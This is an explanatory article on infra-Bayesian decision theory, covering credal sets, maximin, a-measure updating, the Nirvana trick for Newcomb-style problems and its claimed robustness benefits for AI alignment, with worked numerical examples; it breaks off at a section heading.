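# Infra-Bayesian maximin over credal sets and its claimed safety advantages

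## Acting when the true environment is outside the agent's models

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn and choose when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who work on the mathematics of AI alignment, presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, posted online in August 2020 under the names Diffractor and Vanessa. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent would use, and the agent judges a course of action by its worst expected result across that set. Part of the theory's appeal for AI safety is that this yields a guaranteed minimum under stated assumptions, while a Bayesian agent has only a good average. Whether planning for the worst case also makes an agent harder to direct toward arbitrary goals, or only changes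 which actions are reliably good for whatever goal it has, is a separate question.

### The standard setting

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by acting. At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives an observation. The actions and observations so far make up the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation based on the history, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) uses the example of a bird with three levers, each of which releases seeds with a fixed probability that the bird cannot see. The levers are the environment, and "step on the lever that has released seeds most often so far" is a policy. A utility function assigns a number to each history, with higher numbers for histories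 the agent prefers, such as those with more seeds. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history, and therefore the policy's expected utility.

A bird that knew the probabilities would go to the best lever and stay there. Otherwise, it needs a hypothesis class, which is the set of environments it considers, and a prior, which assigns each of those environments a probability before any evidence arrives. Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the environments under which the observations were more likely. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected utility averaged over the prior. Averaging the environments themselves, weighted by the prior, gives another environment. For example, an agent with probability 0.4 on one environment and 0.6 on another behaves exactly as if it faced a single environment that picks between the two at the start with those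 odds. A Bayesian agent therefore acts on one probability distribution, however unsure it is.

### When the truth is missing from the hypothesis class

A learning problem is realizable when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. For a countable hypothesis class, the prior needs only to give the true environment a nonzero probability, which the literature calls a grain of truth. Gelb (2025) explains in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that, with a grain of truth, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees that the agent's predictions will eventually match what happens under the policy it follows, although its beliefs about what would happen under other policies can stay wrong. If the true environment starts with probability zero, no evidence can raise that probability, and the guarantee no longer holds.

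Gelb illustrates the damage with an agent that watches an endless sequence of coin flips. The agent assumes that the flips are independent and that the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Its forecast then follows Laplace's rule of succession: after *h* heads in *n* flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the coin really has a fixed bias, the forecast converges to it. If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the agent's assumptions are false, but the forecast settles at 1/2, the best approximation its hypotheses allow.

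Now suppose the flips come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. After the run of 16 heads, the agent has seen 21 heads in 31 flips and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails. The agent still considers heads more likely for the first 11 of them, but by the end of the run it gives tails a probability of 43/65, or about 0.66. The next 64 flips are all heads. The forecast never settles, because at the end of every long run the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that is about to stop occurring. The number of flips for which it favours the wrong outcome roughly doubles with each run (11, then 21, then 43).

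This sequence is trivial to program, so an agent with a richer hypothesis class could have learned it. The example shows what a misspecified prior can do, but it gives no reason to think misspecification is unavoidable. Showing that it is unavoidable requires an argument about complexity.

An agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be computationally simpler than the agent. The real world contains the agent and other systems at least as complicated, so an exact description of the world cannot be among those hypotheses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) adds that any family of distributions that included the exact laws of physics would be intractably large. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) concludes that realizability is implausible for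 any agent in open-ended deployment. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". They give this false belief probability one because all their hypotheses share it.

Self-reference makes the problem worse. An agent that heard a prediction of its own next action could do the opposite, so it cannot in general have a perfect model of itself. A similar problem arises between agents. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class *H*, but the strategy that does well against everything in *H* may not itself belong to *H*. In that case, if Alice's strategy is in *H*, Bob's must be outside it, and Alice faces an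 opponent she has not allowed for. Finding a general and natural class that contains its own successful learners remains an open problem.

A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that complexity is the obstacle, because a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis that it can't simulate. Suppose a function labels every graph with either the size of its largest clique (a group of points all joined to one another) or the size of its largest independent set (a group with no joins at all), and the learner has to find out which. No efficient learner can hope to compute either number for graphs in general, but it can find out which one the function uses with a single query, by asking for the label of a graph of *n* points in which every pair is joined. The label is *n* if the function measures cliques and 1 if it measures independent sets.

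Kosoy granted the point but thought it mostly immaterial because, outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate, and it seems extremely implausible that anyone could write down a learnable class that contains an exact description of the universe. This seems right in practice, though it supports non-realizability with a plausibility argument rather than a theorem.

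Learning theorists usually respond with agnostic guarantees, which assume nothing about the environment and require only that the learner do nearly as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak list obstacles to this approach. In supervised learning, where the task is to predict labels from examples, some natural problems are computationally intractable in the agnostic version but easy in the realizable one. In reinforcement learning, the agnostic version usually requires an infeasible amount of data. An infra-Bayesian agent tries to learn some property of the world instead of a complete description of it. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example "every other bit is a 0", which an agent can learn and exploit even if the remaining bits are uncomputable.

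### Credal sets and the worst case

To leave the remaining bits open, the agent needs a way of being uncertain without assigning probabilities. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about "unmeasurable" uncertainty in 1921. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, red and black, and the agent knows only that at most 25 are red. An agent with Knightian uncertainty keeps the whole range of possible chances of drawing red, from 0 to 0.25. A Bayesian has to spread a prior over the possibilities, which gives a single chance of red. With equal weight on every number of red balls from 0 to 25, that chance is 0.125.

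That range is an example of a credal set: a closed, convex set of probability distributions, all of which the agent treats as possible without weighting any above another. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, here the chances 0 and 0.25. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. In a master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) points out that these requirements don't affect a worst-case agent's choices, because adding the missing boundary points and mixtures to a set never changes its worst case. For the same reason, worst-case reasoning can ignore real information. Suppose an agent learns that an urn has either at most 25 red balls or at least 75. The mixtures of those two ranges cover every chance from 0 to 1, so in bets on a single draw a worst-case agent behaves as if it had learned nothing.

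The lower expectation of a utility *u* over a credal set *K* is the smallest expected utility that any distribution in *K* gives:

lower expectation of *u* = minimum, over all *P* in *K*, of E_*P*[*u*]

Maximin, called minimax when outcomes are measured as losses, is the rule of choosing the option with the highest lower expectation. For the urn with at most 25 red balls, a ticket that pays 100 dollars on black has a lower expectation of 75 dollars, so the agent will buy it at any price below that. A ticket that pays 100 dollars on red has a lower expectation of zero, so the agent will pay nothing for it. The agent also won't sell a red ticket for less than 25 dollars, the most it could have to pay out on average. It therefore neither buys nor sells red tickets at prices between 0 and 25 dollars, whereas a Bayesian who assigns red a probability of 0.125 buys below 12.50 dollars and sells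 above that.

Very little of this was new in 2020. Daniel Ellsberg had described the relevant choices in 1961, and Kosoy's thesis works through them. Urn I holds 50 red and 50 black balls; urn II holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a 100-dollar bet on red the same as a 100-dollar bet on black from the same urn, but they value bets on urn I more than bets on urn II. No prior reproduces these preferences, because a Bayesian's values for the two bets on each urn must add up to 100 dollars, so the bets on urn II cannot both be worth less than the bets on urn I. Under maximin, with a credal set in which the chance of red in urn II runs from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on urn II is worth 40 dollars and each bet on urn I is worth 50.

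The philosopher Isaac Levi, to whom the term "credal set" goes back, defended sets of probabilities from the 1970s on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi held that a person may decline to name a single probability because they clearly judge that the evidence does not warrant one. Peter Walley built a general statistical theory on this basis in his 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*.

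The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proved in 1989 that a person whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if by maximin, maximising the lowest expected utility over a closed, convex set of priors. Most of the axioms are standard, such as transitivity and continuity, but two are distinctive. One is uncertainty aversion, which says that a person who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. The other weakens the classical independence axiom, under which a preference between two gambles must survive mixing both with any third gamble. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third gamble is a sure thing. Their theorem gives maximin a coherent foundation, but it gives no reason to adopt the rule to a reader who sees nothing rational in uncertainty aversion.

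Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism's main novelty was connecting imprecise probability, the general name for this field, with the theory of reinforcement learning. Kosoy and Appel also generalised the sets so that an agent can update them consistently. A hypothesis in their theory is a partial description of an environment. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well its own movements and the objects it handles, but the best available description of the people around it is a set of distributions. Such a hypothesis is true if, after every history and for every action, the real distribution over the next observation lies inside the set. The agent may have a prior over many partial descriptions, and the theory assumes that at least one of them is true, which is a much weaker form of the old assumption.

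### A bet that a Bayesian accepts

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that a Bayesian could instead put a probability distribution over the convex set and average. Kosoy answered that any such average makes definite predictions about the bits that the hypothesis was meant to leave open. Gelb's example of "Dutch-booking Bayesians" illustrates this difference with bets. A Dutch book is a series of bets that each look acceptable to the person who takes them but together guarantee a loss.

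Two yes-no questions have independent answers, each equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, which is good at predicting both the true answers and a player's responses, chooses which question to ask. The player can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob, the first player, is a Bayesian with a single joint distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice of question. He also assumes that the answer he gives does not influence the real answer, which Gelb calls a normal causality assumption. He therefore always bets. Whatever he believes about how Omega picks questions, once a question arrives he gives one of the two answers a probability of at least 1/2, so betting on it has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 dollars.

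Suppose Bob would say yes to either question. Both answers are right with probability 1/4. Otherwise at least one is wrong, and Omega asks a question he gets wrong. Bob's expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 dollars a round, and by symmetry it is the same for any other pair of answers. Bob still wins one round in four on average, so what Gelb calls a sure loss becomes practically certain only over many rounds.

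Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains every distribution of the kind Bob considered, one for each way Omega might choose the question. If she plans to answer yes to both questions, the worst distribution is the one in which Omega asks a question whose true answer is no whenever there is one, and her lower expectation is −0.475. Every other pair of answers has its own worst distribution and the same lower expectation. Betting on one question and declining the other is slightly worse, at −0.5, because Omega might ask the question she bets on exactly when her answer is wrong. Declining both yields zero under every distribution in the set, so a maximin agent declines both.

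Ingrid would not have declined to bet if she had averaged over her credal set. Under the distribution that is worst for saying yes, no is the right answer three times in four, so saying no earns 0.575 dollars a round. Any single distribution, including an average, makes some bet better than declining. Declining is the best policy only if Ingrid judges each policy by the distribution that is worst for it.

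The strength of this objection to Bayesianism depends on the causality assumption. If Bob had given some weight to the hypothesis that his answer will be wrong three times in four whichever answer he gives, he would have learned from his losses and stopped betting. But under that hypothesis the correct answer depends on the one he gives, and Gelb claims that Bob must either postulate such an odd causal structure or lose money. The objection therefore applies only to Bayesians who exclude that hypothesis from the start.

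It also requires that Omega can foresee the answers. A player who tossed a private coin after hearing the question would be right half the time whatever Omega had chosen, so each bet would be worth 0.05 dollars. Ingrid would use such a coin and bet. Bob could use it too, but if he thinks both answers are equally likely, he has no reason to prefer the coin to a fixed answer. Kosoy and Appel deliberately leave private coins out of the theory. Their policies are deterministic, and they treat a random number generator as part of the environment, so it may be biased or Omega may be able to inspect it.

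## How an infra-Bayesian agent evaluates, chooses and updates

### Laws as hypotheses

Ingrid's credal set covered a single round of betting. An agent that acts over many steps needs hypotheses that also describe how the possible distributions depend on its behaviour. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is therefore a function that takes a policy and returns a credal set of distributions over histories. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series by Gelb that Kosoy and Appel now recommend as an introduction, calls such a function a crisp causal law. "Crisp" means that a distribution is either in the set or not, with nothing in between.

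A law is usually constructed from a set of environments. The credal set for a policy contains the distributions over histories that the policy produces in each of those environments, plus any missing mixtures and boundary points. Suppose a bird knows that its left lever releases a seed with probability 0.5, but knows only that the right lever's probability lies between 0.2 and 0.9. The law returns a single distribution for the policy "press left once" and a range of distributions for "press right once". If a seed is worth 1, the lower expectations are 0.5 and 0.2, so the bird presses left.

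Different sets of environments can produce the same law. For example, suppose a set contains one environment that always gives outcome 0 and another that always gives outcome 1, whatever the agent does. Adding a third environment, in which the outcome matches the agent's action (0 or 1), leaves the law unchanged. An agent that takes action 0 gets the same outcome from the third environment as from the first, and an agent that takes action 1 gets the same outcome as from the second, so no policy could reveal whether the third environment belongs to the set. Kosoy and Appel therefore treat the law, not the set of environments, as the hypothesis.

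A law also determines whether past observations help predict future ones. Suppose an agent guesses coin flips, and its utility is the fraction it guesses correctly. Under one law, the coin has an unknown but fixed bias, so an agent that guesses by Laplace's rule of succession eventually does about as well as one that knows the bias. Under another law, the bias may change at every flip. For any fixed plan of guesses, this law allows a sequence of flips that makes every guess wrong, so every policy has a lower expectation of zero.

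### Weighting the laws

An agent that considered only the second law would have no reason to prefer one guess to another. But an infra-Bayesian agent usually considers many laws and gives each a prior probability. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum of lower expectations:

value of policy π = sum, over all laws *i*, of *w_i* × (lower expectation of utility under law *i* when the agent follows π)

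For each policy, the agent finds the worst case within each law and takes an ordinary average across the laws. It then chooses the policy with the highest average. Aryal and colleagues call this a classical mixture. They contrast it with a Knightian mixture, which pools the sets without weights and takes a single worst case over the pooled set.

Suppose a person gives probability 0.95 to a law under which life goes on as normal, and 0.05 to a law under which a meteor may destroy everything. Under the normal law, going to work is worth 0.6 and spending the day saying goodbye to family is worth 0.5. Under the meteor law, both are worth 0. Work therefore totals 0.57 and goodbyes 0.475, so the person goes to work, just as they would if they had never thought of the meteor. The meteor law does not affect the choice because it adds the same amount to every policy. The same would be true of a law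 under which life was perfect whatever the person did, since it would add 0.05 to every policy.

If goodbyes are worth 0.01 even when the meteor comes, their total rises only to 0.4755, and the person still goes to work. Under a Knightian mixture, the person instead spends every day on goodbyes, because the lower expectation of work is 0 and that of goodbyes is 0.01. In a classical mixture, a law's influence on the choice between two policies is its weight multiplied by the difference between their lower expectations under that law. A law that predicts disaster and has a small weight therefore changes the decision only if that difference is large, or if the policy it favours does almost as well as the other policy under the remaining laws.

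The prior can therefore determine what the agent does when laws reward incompatible actions. If two laws each give utility only after a different sequence of actions, the agent follows the law with more utility at stake after weighting by the prior. An ordinary Bayesian agent's choice can depend on its prior in the same way.

If an agent cannot assign sensible probabilities to complete descriptions of the world, it is not obvious why it can assign them to laws, which are partial descriptions. Kosoy answers that one can imagine starting with an intractable prior that favours simple descriptions and replacing each description with a manageable law that leaves out some of the detail. Alternatively, the probabilities can serve as weights that express how much the designer wants the agent to do well if each law holds, with lower weights for complicated laws because they are harder to learn.

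The second reading seems more secure, because several laws can be true at once. If every second bit of a sequence is 0, then every fourth bit is too, so the weight on each of those laws can't be the probability that it is the only correct one.

### Why ordinary conditioning reverses plans

So far the agent has chosen a whole policy in advance. A learning agent also needs to revise its hypotheses as observations arrive. If it does this in the obvious way, by applying Bayes' rule separately to every distribution in the credal set, it can make a plan, observe exactly what the plan allowed for, and then prefer to do something else.

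Suppose an agent has Knightian uncertainty between two distributions, A and B. Under A, an event E has probability 0.5, and the agent gets utility 0.4 if E does not occur. Under B, E has probability 0.01, and the agent gets utility 0.9 if E does not occur. If E occurs, the agent chooses between two actions. Action x gives utility 1 under A and 0 under B, while action y gives 0.1 under A and 1 under B.

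Before anything happens, a plan to choose x is worth 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 under A and 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.891 under B, so its lower expectation is 0.7. A plan to choose y is worth 0.25 under A and 0.901 under B, so its lower expectation is 0.25. The agent therefore plans to choose x.

Then E occurs. If the agent conditions each distribution separately, x is worth 1 under A and 0 under B, so its lower expectation is 0. Action y is worth 0.1 under A and 1 under B, so its lower expectation is 0.1. The agent now abandons its plan and chooses y, although the plan already took into account everything the agent has learned.

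The reversal happens because conditioning discards both the low probability that B assigned to E, which should count against B after E occurs, and the value of 0.9 that the agent would get under B whenever E failed. B was a good case for the agent overall, so it was never the worst case for x. It becomes the worst case only when the agent ignores the 99% of B in which things went well. A Bayesian with a single distribution can safely discard this information, because the value of the other branch adds the same constant to every action. With a set of distributions, the constant varies between distributions and so affects which one is the worst.

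### The a-measure and its offset

Kosoy and Appel's solution is to keep a record of both facts. In place of a probability distribution, they use an a-measure (short for affine measure), which consists of a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale λ, together with an added constant, the offset *b*. Neither λ nor *b* may be negative. For any utility *f*, the a-measure gives the value

λ × E_μ[*f*] + *b*

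and the lower expectation over a set of a-measures is the smallest such value. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every offset is 0.

When the agent observes E, it updates each a-measure in two ways. It removes from the scaled distribution all histories in which E fails, without stretching what remains back to a total of 1. It then adds to the offset the utility that those histories would have contributed:

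new offset = old offset + λ × (the part of the expected utility under μ that comes from histories in which E fails)

In the example, A becomes a distribution with scale 0.5 and an offset of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. B becomes a distribution with scale 0.01 and an offset of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. Action x is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.7 under A and 0.01 × 0 + 0.891 = 0.891 under B. The values of both x and y are the same as before E occurred, so the agent keeps to its plan.

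The scale alone would not have stopped the agent from switching to y, because scaling down an unlikely distribution makes its values smaller and so more likely to be the minimum. Without the offsets, x would be worth 0.5 under A and 0 under B, while y would be worth 0.05 under A and 0.01 under B.

The last step, renormalisation, adjusts the values so that they again meet two conditions stated by Aryal and colleagues: a utility that is 0 everywhere must have a lower expectation of 0, and a utility that is 1 everywhere must have a lower expectation of 1. After the update above, those lower expectations are 0.2 and 0.7, so the agent subtracts 0.2 from every offset and then divides every scale and offset by 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. A ends up with scale 1 and offset 0, and B with scale 0.02 and offset 1.382. The agent's ranking of the actions cannot change, because every action's value undergoes the same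 subtraction and division.

| Stage | x under A | x under B | Lower expectation of x | y under A | y under B | Lower expectation of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before E | 0.7 | 0.891 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.901 | 0.25 |
| After E, each distribution conditioned | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| After E, scale only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| After E, scale and offset | 0.7 | 0.891 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.901 | 0.25 |
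| After renormalisation | 1 | 1.382 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.402 | 0.1 |

B's offset is now larger than any utility possible under A, so B can no longer be the worst case and the agent acts as if A were certain. If the two lower expectations had been equal, the division would have been undefined. They are equal when nothing the agent does after the observation can improve its worst case, which corresponds to Bayes' rule being undefined for an event of probability zero.

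An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of a-measures that satisfies the two conditions and some technical ones. The theory needs this larger class because updating a credal set generally produces something that is no longer a credal set, as a reply under Kosoy and Appel's post *Belief functions and decision theory* points out.

Infradistributions are closely related to probability distributions. The main mathematical difference is in how they value combinations of bets. An ordinary expectation is linear, so half of one bet plus half of another is worth the average of the two. Under an infradistribution, the combination may be worth more than the average but never less. With the urn that holds at most 25 red balls, a 100-dollar ticket on red was worth 0 and one on black was worth 75. Half of each ticket pays 50 dollars whatever the colour, which is more than the average of 37.50. This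 property is the uncertainty aversion in Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

### What the update depends on

To fill in the offset, an agent has to know what it would have received if the observation had been different, which depends on its utility function and on what it would have done in that case. Kosoy and Appel show how much this can matter with an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first of two environments, the agent gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin shows tails, whatever it says. If the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

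The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. Matching the coin is worth 1 and 0.25, so its lower expectation is 0.25. After the coin shows heads, an agent with the best plan carries offsets of 0.5 and 0.25 from the tails branch. Saying "tails" is still best, with a lower expectation of 0.5 against 0.25 for saying "heads".

Suppose instead that the agent had committed to saying "heads" whenever the coin showed tails. The offsets would then be 0 and 0.25. After the coin shows heads, saying "heads" would have a lower expectation of 0.25 and saying "tails" a lower expectation of 0. So the best response to an observation depends on what the agent would have done after a different observation.

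An updated infradistribution therefore depends partly on the agent's utility function, so two agents with the same hypotheses and observations but different utility functions can end up with different infradistributions. Economists had already met the same dependence when studying *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that updated preferences respect the plans the agent made beforehand. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, from 2011, notes that for maximin agents such updating must depend on the payoffs available in the problem, on the plan that was best at the start, or on both.

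*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) had already given dynamically consistent update rules for Gilboa and Schmeidler's preferences. These rules apply Bayes' rule to some of the distributions in the set and discard the rest. In the example with E, discarding B and conditioning A would give x a value of 1 and y a value of 0.1, the same values that the infra-Bayesian agent reaches after renormalisation. Kosoy and Appel add a way to keep every distribution and let the scales and offsets determine which ones still matter. With this method, an agent that updates on one observation and then on another ends up in the same state as an agent that updates on both at once.

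Whether an agent should want dynamic consistency is open to dispute. One could argue that an agent that has seen the coin land heads has no reason to care about the tails branch, and that a limited agent that often revises its concepts gains little from sticking to old plans. Kosoy replies that updating by Bayes' rule involves the same kind of commitment, since a prior is subjective and only consistency requires later beliefs to follow from it. Kosoy also points out that regret bounds measure a learning agent's performance from the standpoint of its prior, so an algorithm built to satisfy them should keep acting from that standpoint. That is a good reason for a learning algorithm with a fixed set of hypotheses, but a weaker one for an agent whose reasoning improves over time, and Kosoy accepts that such an agent may need a different kind of update.

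### Updating the prior

An agent with several laws updates each one separately and then changes their weights. An ordinary Bayesian multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation. Kosoy and Appel prove an analogous rule in which the multiplier is the gap between the two lower expectations used in renormalisation. This gap measures how much the agent's worst case can still vary after the observation.

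Suppose the law that contains A and B has a prior weight of 0.3, and a second law, a single distribution that gives E a probability of 0.1, has a weight of 0.7. For a single distribution, the gap equals the ordinary probability. After E occurs, each weight is multiplied by its law's gap, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, or about 0.68 and 0.32 after normalizing. If every law is a single distribution, this is Bayes' rule. A law under which the agent's choices no longer make a difference has a gap of zero, so it loses all its weight, and the agent then considers only the remaining laws.

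These sets contain infinitely many a-measures, but in small problems a computer need not store them all. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that stores only the corners of each set, since the minimum of a linear quantity over a convex set always occurs at a corner. Before renormalisation, the update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it never creates new corners. In their simulations, the agent behaved identically to a Bayesian agent when given a single a-measure.

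### Environments that predict the policy

All the environments so far respond to the agent's actions. Some environments respond to its policy, for example because they contain someone who can predict what the agent would do. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains 1 dollar. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts 10 dollars in an opaque box if it foresees that the agent will take only that box ("one-boxing"), and leaves it empty if it foresees that the agent will take both ("two-boxing").

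A set of ordinary environments does not capture this. If the agent considers one environment in which the opaque box is full and another in which it is empty, one-boxing yields 10 or 0 and two-boxing yields 11 or 1. The lower expectation is 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes. These environments leave out the fact that a perfect predictor never leaves the box empty when the agent one-boxes.

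Kosoy and Appel repair this with what they call the Nirvana trick. For each policy that the predictor might foresee, they add an environment in which that prediction is fixed in advance. If the agent ever acts against the fixed prediction, it enters "Nirvana", a state with infinite reward. The agent evaluates each policy by its worst case, and infinite reward is never the worst case, so only the environments with a correct prediction affect the evaluation.

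| Policy | Payoff if predicted to one-box | Payoff if predicted to two-box | Lowest payoff without the trick | Lowest payoff with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the trick, the 0 and the 11 become infinite, and the agent one-boxes for 10 dollars. It doesn't expect to reach Nirvana, because it plans for the worst case, in which the prediction is correct. The trick depends on this worst-case rule. If a mistaken prediction led to an infinite loss instead, a maximin agent would value every policy at minus infinity and couldn't choose between them. An agent that planned for the best case would still one-box.

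Infinite reward causes a problem if the agent can randomize. An agent that could toss a private coin to decide between one and two boxes would contradict either fixed prediction half the time, so the toss would look infinitely valuable. This is another reason Kosoy and Appel use deterministic policies. *Belief functions and decision theory* also describes a milder version, in which Nirvana pays the maximum ordinary reward at every step from then on. That version fits learning theory better, but it is too weak to rule out mistaken predictions about situations that are very unlikely or far in the future.

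A later part of Gelb's series, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, does without Nirvana. It uses losses between 0 and 1 and allows the outcome probabilities to sum to less than 1. The missing probability represents a logical contradiction and contributes no loss. If the agent one-boxes when the fixed prediction was two-boxing, all the probability disappears and the loss is zero. Because the agent looks for the largest loss, contradictions again have no effect on its choice. The trick then looks less arbitrary, since a contradictory case has no probability.

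This device, combined with the offset, also handles the problem of counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. On tails, it gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that sees heads and discards the tails branch will refuse. An infra-Bayesian agent pays, because its offset still contains the 5,000 dollars that tails would have contributed to a policy of paying. Gelb notes that the two best-known rival theories both recommend refusing. These are causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, and evidential decision theory, which treats the action as evidence about the world.

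### Imperfect predictors and unseen situations

Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs in the table and a predictor with accuracy α, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A one-boxer finds the opaque box full with probability α, so one-boxing is worth 10α dollars on average. A two-boxer finds it full with probability 1 − α and always gets the extra dollar, so two-boxing is worth 10(1 − α) + 1 = 11 − 10α dollars. The two are equal at α = 0.55, with one-boxing better above that accuracy and two-boxing better below it. At α = 0.9, for example, one-boxing averages 9 dollars and two-boxing averages 2. In the simulations, the agent chose the better policy on both sides of the threshold.

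This confirms that the program works, but it barely tests maximin. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had no Knightian uncertainty and nothing to learn. A Bayesian agent that compared whole policies and modeled the predictor's dependence on them would do the same calculation. The advantage here comes from using a hypothesis that takes the policy as input. The worst-case rule becomes important when the agent does not know what the predictor has foreseen and has to represent the dependence through a set of environments, as in the Nirvana trick.

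The trick itself fails when a prediction concerns a situation that never arises. Suppose both boxes are transparent. One always holds 1,000 dollars, and a perfect predictor puts 1 million dollars in the other only if it foresees that the agent, on seeing that box full, would take it alone. An agent whose policy is to take only the second box if it is full, and both boxes if it is empty, would find it full and leave with 1 million dollars. But when the agent evaluates this policy, it must also consider the environment in which the predictor expects it to take both boxes either way. In that environment the second box is empty, so the agent takes both and gets 1,000 dollars. It never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction, and Nirvana doesn't rule the environment out. The policy's lower expectation is therefore 1,000 dollars, the same as for always taking both boxes, so the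 agent has no reason to prefer it.

Gelb calls the missing condition pseudocausality. Roughly, a problem fails it if some inferior policy differs from the best one only in situations that never occur under the inferior policy. When the condition holds and the problem repeats, the agent's optimal policies approach the true optimum as the agent gives more weight to later rounds.

Adding a little noise to the predictor can make the agent choose the right policy. Suppose the predictor fills the second box with a small probability ε even when it expects the agent to take both. An agent with the better policy will then sometimes see a full box, take it alone, and contradict the prediction. If a contradiction earns infinite reward, any chance of one rules that environment out. In the version with bounded losses, the two policies still tie in a single round, and the better one wins only over many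 rounds. At ε = 0.01, the probability that a repeated wrong prediction goes uncontradicted is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, over 100 rounds and below 0.01 over 500.

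## The case that worst-case guarantees suit alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people they serve intend. Kosoy and Pathak treat it as a learning problem in a world shared by several agents, some of them AIs that each try to act in the interests of their own users. No agent has full information about the world or about the other agents' behaviour and goals. A proof that such an AI will do well must make assumptions about the world in which it learns. Kosoy, Appel and Gelb argue that the usual assumption, realizability, is false where a proof would be most valuable, and that infra-Bayesianism replaces it with an assumption that could be true.

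### Replacing a false assumption

A theorem that assumes realizability guarantees nothing about what the learner will do when the true environment is missing from the hypothesis class. In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Gelb presents infra-Bayesianism as a response to this problem.

Engineers can often manage without a proof when they can test a system in the conditions it will face and correct its mistakes. They most need a proof for a capable system that will act among people, markets and other AIs in conditions nobody has tested. Kosoy and Pathak point out that such a system may face another system that runs similar source code or can predict its actions, in which case realizability fails.

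*Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives a separate reason to want worst-case results. A safety argument about average behaviour offers little assurance if an attacker can force a system into rare but unsafe states. This supports worst-case guarantees in general, though not infra-Bayesianism in particular.

Appel and Kosoy find limitations in three other ways to weaken realizability. One lets the environment differ somewhat from the hypotheses and adds a penalty to the guarantee for every round. If the mismatch adds a loss of 0.02 per round, the learner may lose 20,000 over a million rounds, and further learning never brings the average loss below 0.02. This approach also typically requires a model that is nearly right everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often work well in some regions and poorly in others.

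Another approach lets the environment change adversarially between episodes. In reinforcement learning, this often requires an infeasible amount of data, and the environment must still have a simple, exact description within each episode.

Appel and Kosoy build on the remaining approach, which uses robust Markov decision processes. In these, the current state and action determine a set of probability distributions over the next state, rather than a single distribution, and an adversary may choose from the set. Most earlier work on learning in these processes assumed that the agent trains in a simulator and that the real world lies within a certain distance of it. That requires an accurate simulator that the agent can model exactly. Appel and Kosoy drop both requirements, so their agent learns directly from the world.

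A self-driving car is another example, besides the household robot. Drivers have their own quirks, and the probability that an unknown object comes within sensor range varies by day and area. The car can't model the traffic completely, but a hypothesis that limits how fast other cars can brake or turn may well be true.

### A floor under expected utility

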